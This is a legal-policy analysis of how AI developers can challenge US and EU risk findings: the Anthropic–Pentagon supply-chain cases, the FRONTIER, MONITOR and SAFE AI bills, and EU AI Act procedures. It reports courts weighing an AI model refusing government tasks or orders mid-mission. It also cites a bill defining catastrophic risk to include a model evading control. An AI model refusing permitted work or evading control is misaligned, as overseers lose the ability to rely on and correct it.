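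Lin applied a rule from *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Under *Hesai*, before the government labels an organization a national security risk, it must notify the organization, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and allow at least a written rebuttal. It can skip these steps only by showing a particular need for urgency. The D.C. Circuit had earlier applied the same rule to groups designated as foreign terrorist organizations. Lin saw no principled reason to treat a supply-chain designation differently, so Anthropic was entitled to notice even though section 3252 doesn't require it.

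#### "Arbitrary and capricious"

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision qualifies if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to attribute to its expertise. The challenger has the burden of persuasion, and the court isn't supposed to substitute its own view of the risk.

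Lin held that the finding failed even this forgiving test. The explanation contradicted the evidence, and the record contained no discussion of a milder measure, such as ending the contract normally. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin also concluded that the stated reason was a pretext. On March 4, a day after the finding, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and a week before that Hegseth had talked of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude. In Lin's view, officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized them, and doing so also violated the First Amendment.

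Lin separately held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, because the law is about covert acts and the company had stated its terms openly. The government argued that a supplier this hostile might turn to sabotage, but she wrote that the government had no articulable basis for the suspicion.

Lin canceled the designation and barred the government from enforcing it, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. Hesai also won, but the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors in its case, so the court returned the designation to the Pentagon without canceling it. A developer that proves only that it got no hearing may therefore win its case but remain restricted while the agency tries again.

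### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

The findings took effect the day Hegseth made them, and Anthropic asked each court to suspend the finding it was reviewing. Lin did so on March 26 with a preliminary injunction that lasted until her final ruling. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8.

A company asking for a stay must make a strong showing that it is likely to win. The court also considers whether the company will suffer harm that no later ruling can repair, how a stay would affect the other side, and the public interest. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the three-judge panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and decided on the other considerations without saying who was likely to win.

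The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost income from the government. But they saw the harm as mainly financial and uncertain in size. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and had told his staff that Claude was now second in the App Store. The judges weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against making the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a significant armed conflict, which would mean judges managing how the military gets vital technology in wartime.

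The panel was understandably reluctant to interfere with wartime purchasing, but a court can weigh harm this way without deciding whether the finding is correct. Other developers' losses from a restriction will usually be financial too. The panel agreed to move quickly and heard argument on May 19, but its decision came more than six months after the finding, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

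MeriTalk explained that under the two interim rulings, defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could keep using it.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the finding

In the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had blocked government users more than once. One case was probably a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. Lin had noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix that problem. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the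 contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation, which left officials unsure whether the model would do what they needed.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, so the finding did not require bad faith. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He was also not persuaded by the point that Anthropic has no kill switch, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". In his view, Hegseth could reject milder measures and choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

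This is a reasonable description of a military buyer's problem. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* likewise argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. If the model refuses an order mid-mission, the commander has the same problem whatever the supplier intended.

The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Many others filed in support of Anthropic, including employees of OpenAI and Google, former judges and retired military leaders. Outsiders could file briefs, but under the statute only a party that the government has notified of an exclusion can bring the case.

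#### Notice after the fact

Section 4713 normally requires notice before a finding, but Hegseth used the exception for urgency. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received a notice on March 4 but did not get the determination until March 19. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider, so the company could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The due process claim also failed, because the need to act quickly justified notifying Anthropic promptly after the exclusion instead of before it.

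The majority's reasoning makes some sense, since if Anthropic's best arguments didn't persuade Hegseth in May, they might well have failed in February. But he heard them three months after telling the public that his decision was final, and reversing it would have meant admitting a mistake. The majority's approach also encourages agencies to act first and hold the hearing later, because an official's rejection of the company's arguments then becomes the reason the missing notice did no harm. Lin had taken the opposite view under section 3252, citing *Hesai* to support her position that a court cannot presume an earlier chance to respond would have changed nothing.

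#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, Congress meant the word to cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to choose between accepting the secretary's terms and risking the same designation as a security threat. At the May hearing, Law&Crime reports, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness".

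### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the petition was apparently still pending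 in early December 2026.

The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's final ruling has probably made that appeal moot, so the government would now have to appeal the August decision itself. Until a higher court rules otherwise, the section 3252 finding is void, but the section 4713 finding stands and is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

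### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the split comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. Because Anthropic openly restricts what Claude will do, it has little chance under a law that covers any manipulation, but a very good chance under one that requires subversion by an adversary. The wording did not make the split inevitable, though, because Henderson read the broader law much as Lin read the narrower one.

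The courts did disagree on the constitutional claims, which don't depend on either definition. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. One likely reason is that Lin was reviewing more government actions. Her case included measures that look like punishment: Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in any statute. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like a buyer choosing what to buy.

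Both courts said they owed the government deference on national security but applied it differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Lin wanted a reason to think Anthropic in particular was dangerous. She seems right that unpredictability alone cannot justify singling out one supplier, since every company's models are unpredictable. The majority's better argument is that Anthropic had insisted on limits the Pentagon considered unacceptable.

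The two courts also disagreed about urgency. The government's position looks weakest here, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and an agency that can keep using a product for that long can usually take a week to hear from the company that makes it.

### What a developer could take from the two rulings

A developer disputing a test of what a model can do would face many of the questions raised in these cases, although neither court reviewed such a test or decided whether Claude was reliable enough for war.

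Lin's ruling is most useful to a developer who can show that the government has made a factual mistake. The government abandoned its main argument because of detailed sworn evidence about how Claude works. In the June dispute over Fable, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could have had a similar effect, and *Hesai* would have supported a demand to see the government's evidence first. The export-control statute would not have blocked a due process claim, because such a claim rests on the Constitution.

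In a case like that, however, the government would have a better argument for urgency, because attackers could exploit a serious bypass during the notice period, much as a terrorist group can move its money. *Hesai* also requires disclosure only of unclassified material, so it would be little help in contesting the classified test in Trump's June executive order.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that a developer's chance of overturning a finding depends heavily on how the law defines the risk. Anthropic disproved the claim that it could switch Claude off but still lost, because the definition was broad enough for the government to rely on other grounds. A law that let an agency restrict any model that "may" help an attacker would leave developers in the same position. They would have a better chance under a law that required the agency to show that a model gives attackers abilities they can't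 get elsewhere, because developers could test that claim.

The ruling also makes it harder for a developer that receives late notice to decide whether to respond in full. If it does and the agency rejects the response, a court may treat the lack of timely notice as harmless. But a developer that holds back gives up its best chance to correct the finding quickly, and a judge may later ask why it never gave the agency its evidence. Responding in full is probably still better, because it puts the developer's evidence on record before a court reviews the finding.

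## Appeal rights in the US bills on frontier AI

The export-control and military supply-chain laws that officials used against Anthropic contain no procedure for disputing what an AI model can do, but several bills would create one. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December, when none of the three was law. The appeal procedure described here comes from FRONTIER's July text, and the revision may have changed it.

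### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government could see a lot but act only on large events.

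That threshold may be lower than it looks. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk rather than the harm, so the secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if any attack is a year away. A developer would answer that this makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court would have to decide between the two readings.

The definition also affects what evidence a developer would need. It excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. In June, Anthropic's main evidence was that other AI models could reproduce what Fable had done. Under this exclusion, it would have done better to show that an ordinary security scanner could. (It could still have argued that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available", so the comparison wouldn't be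 worthless.)

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to reply and to fix the problem. If the secretary decides in writing that the risk is too imminent for that, the secretary can issue the order first, and the chance to fix the problem follows promptly. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It lasts up to 45 days or, if the developer asks for a hearing, until seven days after the secretary's decision, whichever comes first.

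To restrict the model for longer, the secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the secretary has published test methods that bear on the question, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

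Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The developer can apply to have it lifted at any time, and the secretary has 14 days to answer. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model, so a developer can't avoid the order by retraining the model and releasing it again. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes.

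### When the developer would first be heard

Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, has released its model Wren to the public. The secretary receives a warning that Wren can help criminals shut down hospital networks, decides there is no time to give notice, and suspends the model. Alder applies for a hearing two days later.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alder receives the provisional order and withdraws Wren |
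| 2 | Alder applies for an expedited hearing (the deadline is day 10) |
| 3 | Deadline for the secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 32 | Deadline for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 38 | The secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional order would lapse |
| 39 | Alder sues |
| 49 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 128 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |

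Alder might be able to make its case informally in the first few days, while it tries to fix the problem, but it could wait a month for a hearing and longer to reach a judge. The June controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so an equally short dispute could end before the hearing decision was due. The bill would still have improved Anthropic's position in the negotiations, because the order would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and Lutnick's letter did neither.

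At the hearing, the secretary must give Alder all the information behind the order. The hearing provision has no exception for secrets, so it goes further than *Hesai*, which covers only unclassified material. The secretary also bears the burden of proof, but only has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal agencies also use it when they suspend suppliers, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If it means the same here, Wren's 23 break-ins on practice networks might well be adequate.

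The person who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing. The secretary can appoint an officer to run the hearing, but that officer need not be independent. The hearing is therefore a form of reconsideration rather than a merits appeal, though it gives better access to evidence than reconsideration usually does.

### What the courts could do

Alder would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington and could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 39, Alder might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which limits the abuse, but a single order could still last about twice as long as Fable was off the market.

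An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. Anthropic claimed before Judge Lin that officials were punishing it for its speech. A similar claim under the act would be about how the secretary used the authority, so it wouldn't clearly fit the exception.

The court reviews a final order under the same "arbitrary and capricious" test that Lin used, and the order stays in force during the review. The court could suspend the order "only if" it determines that the order is unlawful, so Alder might have to win the whole case, not just show that it is likely to win, to get any temporary relief.

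Some of this is reasonable, because if Wren really could shut down hospitals, a judge who suspended the order after a quick look at the evidence could do great harm. But a judge could check within a few days whether the secretary had given any reasons, or had good grounds for skipping notice, without deciding how dangerous Wren is. The bill doesn't allow even this check until the secretary issues a final order.

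In return, developers would get a strong protection, because Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any restriction imposed for that reason without using Section 8. This would probably prevent a repeat of the June letter if the government gave the same kind of reason, but an official could still give a different one, such as foreign access to the technology.

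In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. FRONTIER's exclusivity clause carries some of the same risk, because it removes other federal tools for handling the most urgent cases.

### Customers, researchers and the public

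Only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. A hospital that uses Wren to find its own security flaws would have neither right. It might be able to sue over a final order, since the section on court review doesn't limit who may bring a case, but it would have to show the kind of injury that US courts require. An outside researcher with evidence that the government's test was flawed could offer it to Alder or send it to the secretary, who wouldn't have to answer. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to publish provisional orders, so a researcher might not know which finding to dispute until the final order came out.

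People who think the secretary should have acted are worse off. Under the bill, the secretary "may" issue an order, and there is no procedure for requesting one. The hospital could write a letter, but the secretary would not have to reply by any deadline or explain a refusal.

A lawsuit would probably fail too. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can override that presumption by writing rules for when an agency must act. Under the July text, the secretary "shall" lift an order once the risk has passed, but there is no similar rule for when the secretary must issue one.

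### Disputing an independent verifier

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to assess how a developer manages risk. The July bill would require a developer to hire an IVO if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The IVO judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A favorable opinion is the closest thing in the bill to outside clearance.

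The under secretary for AI security, a new Commerce Department official, could order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" the IVO's findings. The IVO would also have to report within seven days if it decided that new information had invalidated its earlier approval. No one else could force a second review. The hospital could read a redacted copy of the assessment on the developer's website, but only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge the redactions.

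The bill also closes most other routes. It exempts an IVO's full report from the Freedom of Information Act, so a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's, which *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) also covers, could not obtain it. The IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only money could not sue the IVO.

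Developers have less protection when an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, and the referral rule gives the developer no right to reply first. The bill does give developers seven days to respond to an IVO's supplemental report, but by then the secretary may already have issued an order.

A referral imposes no restrictions by itself, so the developer would contest it at the hearing on the provisional order. If the secretary relied on the referral, the developer could see it at the hearing and challenge the IVO's methods. If the secretary took no action, the developer would face no restriction but would have no formal way to dispute the referral.

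IVOs might refer too readily. An IVO can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. The grounds for losing a license don't specifically include raising a false alarm. But the developer hires the IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. It is hard to know which pressure would be stronger, and the bill's conflict-of-interest rules would matter a lot.

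### The December bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a similar structure in all three December bills: a new Commerce regulator would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in ways that would change who needs to appeal:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
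| Who assesses models | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Basis for controlling release | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

MONITOR's licensing system would keep a model unavailable until the government approves it, whereas FRONTIER's July text leaves a model available until the secretary acts. A developer waiting for a license under MONITOR gains nothing if a court suspends a refusal, because it still has no license. It most needs a deadline for the government's decision and a rule for what happens if the government misses it.

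The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework in which developers could release a model if CAISI didn't finish its tests in time. The institute points out that the testing requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If developers instead had to wait for the results, a small agency could block a safe model just by being slow.

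Licensing has an advantage for people worried about false clearances, because each approval is a decision that a court could in principle review. Under section 8, by contrast, a model stays on the market because the secretary has not acted. A hospital's ability to seek review of an approval would depend on whether it had standing.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would both set the standard and run the test. A developer might therefore need one route for disputing a test result and another for disputing the standard. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and emergency powers for "a serious and immediate danger", but does not describe a hearing or specify who would bear the burden of proof.

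Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but that most other measures would take 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, a developer who received an early order would have little basis for judging whether it was justified. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could help some victims after the fact, but probably not a hospital attacked by a criminal who used Wren deliberately.

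None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could try to give its residents rights that the federal bills leave out. FRONTIER's July version would have overridden such laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Outside assessments may begin before any of these bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

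### If releasing a model is speech

Developers could also argue that the Constitution requires strong appeal rights. If releasing a model is speech protected by the First Amendment, a rule requiring approval before release would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, so the rule would need clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government.

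The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A Baltimore theater owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the censorship law because it left the owner to go to court and persuade a judge. The Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and, within a short, fixed time, either approve the film or go to court, where a judge must decide promptly.

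Section 8 would probably fall short of that standard. It sets deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the secretary at the hearing. But most claims could not reach a judge for up to 45 days, and the developer would then have to sue and show that the secretary acted unreasonably. MONITOR would be even more like film censorship, since nobody could release an advanced model without permission.

The first premise is the weak one. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by a training process, and nobody wrote them as a message or can read them as one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are much more like a machine part. Even when code is speech, courts have let the government regulate what it does. For example, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) upheld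 an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs.

A developer could reply that people read a model's answers, and that its choices about how the model answers are expressive. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that explains politics than for one that breaks into networks. Even if a court accepted it, the developer might not get all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large park events didn't need all of them, because it wasn't aimed at what people said. A government that restricts Wren for its hacking skills would argue that its restriction isn't aimed at speech either.

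Developers shouldn't count on the speech argument, but they may not need it to get a hearing. Lin's due process ruling already supports notice and a chance to reply, whether or not weights are speech. The speech argument would get developers to a judge faster and put a heavier burden on the government. It wouldn't help someone who thinks the government was wrong to allow a model's release, because it protects people who want to publish.

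## The European Union's rules for challenging a finding of systemic risk

The European Union already has a law of the kind Congress is debating, the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the parts that cover general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The Act calls a developer a "provider".

The European Commission can make two kinds of finding about a general-purpose AI model. The first is that the model poses a "systemic risk", which means roughly a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model stays on the market, but the provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The second is that the provider has done these things badly, which can lead to a fine or a recall. The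 Commission issues no clearance that anyone could contest, because a provider doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU.

### Arguing with a compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Suppose Alder used three times that many to train Wren. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of that part of the Act, requires Alder to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Alder may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that Wren, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't show this, the Commission must reject them, so Alder has the burden of proof.

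Wren's developer would probably do best to argue that it trained the model inefficiently and that Wren is much weaker than the leading models. This argument may get easier to make over time, because the leading models keep improving while the threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it. Pointing to Wren's filter would probably not work as well, because the Act ties systemic risk to what a model can do, and someone who stole Wren could run it without the filter.

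The AI Act's wording closely follows the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest online platforms, which also sets numerical thresholds and lets companies argue for an exception. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should be exempt even though they met the thresholds. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its high market value came mostly from its business in China, but the EU's General Court sided with the Commission in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued. Alder might have a slightly easier task, because the Digital Markets Act requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question and the AI Act leaves that word out.

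Article 52 doesn't give the Commission a deadline for answering, and it doesn't suspend the extra duties while Alder waits.

The Commission itself can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if the model is below the compute threshold. The criteria include the model's size, training data and number of users. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that work as agents. A provider would find such a designation harder to dispute than a compute count, because it doesn't depend on a single number.

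A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may still decline to reassess. Because the reasons must be new, Alder would have to go to court if the Commission had misread Wren's original test results. Six months is also a long time for an AI model, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less time than that. The right to reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated itself, and Article 52 doesn't mention providers that crossed the compute threshold, argued for an exception and lost.

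### How the Commission would test Wren

Suppose Wren now counts as a systemic-risk model, and the AI Office doubts what Alder has told it about the filter. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It has to give reasons when it asks for access to the model, but Article 92 doesn't give the provider a chance to object first.

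The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the testers' access to include Wren's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that Alder's own employees have. The Commission may also require Alder to turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. That keeps the test questions secret, but Alder then couldn't use its own records to check the test. If the testers' software counted four break-ins that never happened, Alder would need the Commission's records to find out.

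The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. Alder may send "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert is unqualified or not independent. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. A contract with a rival might meet that standard, but a complaint that the expert knows little about network security probably wouldn't unless the gap was obvious. The evaluation continues while the Commission considers the objection.

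The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, without an open call. The panel can warn the Commission about dangerous models, so a member who helped write a warning about Wren could later evaluate the model. The independence rules mainly cover ties to companies, so Alder would have to argue that someone who has already reached a view cannot be objective. That concern is reasonable but hard to prove "unequivocally".

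### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

If the Commission thinks that Alder has broken the rules and is considering a fine, it must first send Alder its preliminary findings. The fine can be as high as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). After receiving the findings, Alder has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, but at the maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that allows nearly 40,000 words, and purely evidential annexes don't count. The deadline is a bigger problem than the page limit, because three weeks is enough to recount break-ins but probably not to design and run a new set of attacks on the filter.

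The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing. In EU competition cases, companies can ask for one, and a hearing officer settles disputes about the procedure.

Alder can see the Commission's file at this stage. Its own staff get every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom Alder hires and names in advance, normally get the documents in full. These outsiders must not reveal the documents' contents to Alder, and any of them who takes a job with Alder or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must report it.

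This handles secret evidence reasonably well. Suppose the Commission relies partly on confidential tests of a rival's unreleased model to say that Wren gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. Alder shouldn't see those tests, but its outside expert could check whether the comparison was fair. The same arrangement could cover hazardous details, such as a record of how testers got past another company's safeguards. Its weakness is that the expert can't ask Alder's engineers, who know Wren best, anything that would reveal what is in the file.

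Access to the file excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. If AI Office staff ran the tests, the Commission might argue that their working records are internal. Alder would answer that it can't respond to a score without seeing how the testers produced it. The regulation doesn't settle this dispute, which could be the most important one about the file when the finding is technical.

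### Decisions other than fines

These rights apply only when the Commission is considering a fine, yet some of its other decisions could cost Alder much more. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

Article 94 partly fills the gap by applying a rule from the EU's general law on product safety checks. Under that rule, an authority must state its exact grounds and give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them,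 along with rights to see their file and receive reasons for the decision.

| Commission decision | The provider's chance to respond |
|---|---|
| Rejecting an argument against the compute presumption | The argument sent with the notification |
| Designating a model itself | None in Article 52, so the provider relies on the Charter and probably Article 94 |
| Requesting mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | At least 10 working days, or a hearing afterwards if urgent |
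| Interim measures before proceedings open | None in the regulation, but probably a hearing afterwards under Article 94 |
| Imposing a fine | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days and access to the file |

The interim measures are the most drastic. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening any proceedings if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a "prima facie" finding (one that looks right at first sight) that the provider broke the rules. The regulation doesn't specify how long such an order lasts, whereas FRONTIER's provisional orders would normally lapse after 45 days. Danger alone isn't enough for the Commission to act, but that may not protect Alder much, because providers have a broad duty to reduce systemic risks and a dangerous model will usually be evidence that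 they haven't.

Alder could reasonably argue that the Commission gave itself this power. Article 93, the Act's list of measures, doesn't include interim orders, and the Commission wrote the regulation under provisions that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. EU courts can strike down a detailed rule that goes beyond the law it implements. The Commission would reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only deals with timing.

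### How far this is inquisitorial

The procedure is almost entirely inquisitorial until the Commission issues its preliminary findings. The Commission decides what to test, chooses the experts, collects the evidence and draws the first conclusions. Alder has no right under the regulation to propose tests, watch them or question the person who ran them. The procedure then becomes adversarial, and Alder's lawyers and experts challenge the evidence in writing. But the Commission rules on these objections to its own case, so no neutral body decides the dispute unless someone goes to court.

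The compute presumption doesn't fit the inquisitorial model very well either, because Alder has to supply the facts.

This arrangement suits a technical question in some ways. The Commission can get access that no litigant could easily obtain, and Alder can't overwhelm the case with hired experts. But it depends heavily on the AI Office having enough good people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety before enforcement began at 40. That is more than CAISI has, but those 40 people are responsible for every advanced model sold in the EU.

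### What everyone else can do

Companies that build products on someone else's model have the strongest position among third parties. Article 89 gives these "downstream providers" the right to complain that a model's provider has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* covers failures to evaluate a model or reduce its systemic risks. The Commission doesn't have to open proceedings, but if it does so because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. A software firm that depends on Alder for access to Wren may be reluctant to complain.

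The hospital from the earlier example is in a weaker position if it only fears an attack. Article 85 lets anyone complain about a breach of the Act, and the authority that receives the complaint must take it into account. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. It excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. So the hospital could use it to complain about a chatbot built on Wren, but not to complain that Alder had failed to make Wren safe.

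Alder's staff have a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to a provider report a breach anonymously, follow the report's progress and answer questions. When a model has been wrongly cleared, such a report may be more useful than any public complaint, because staff often know things that outsiders can't.

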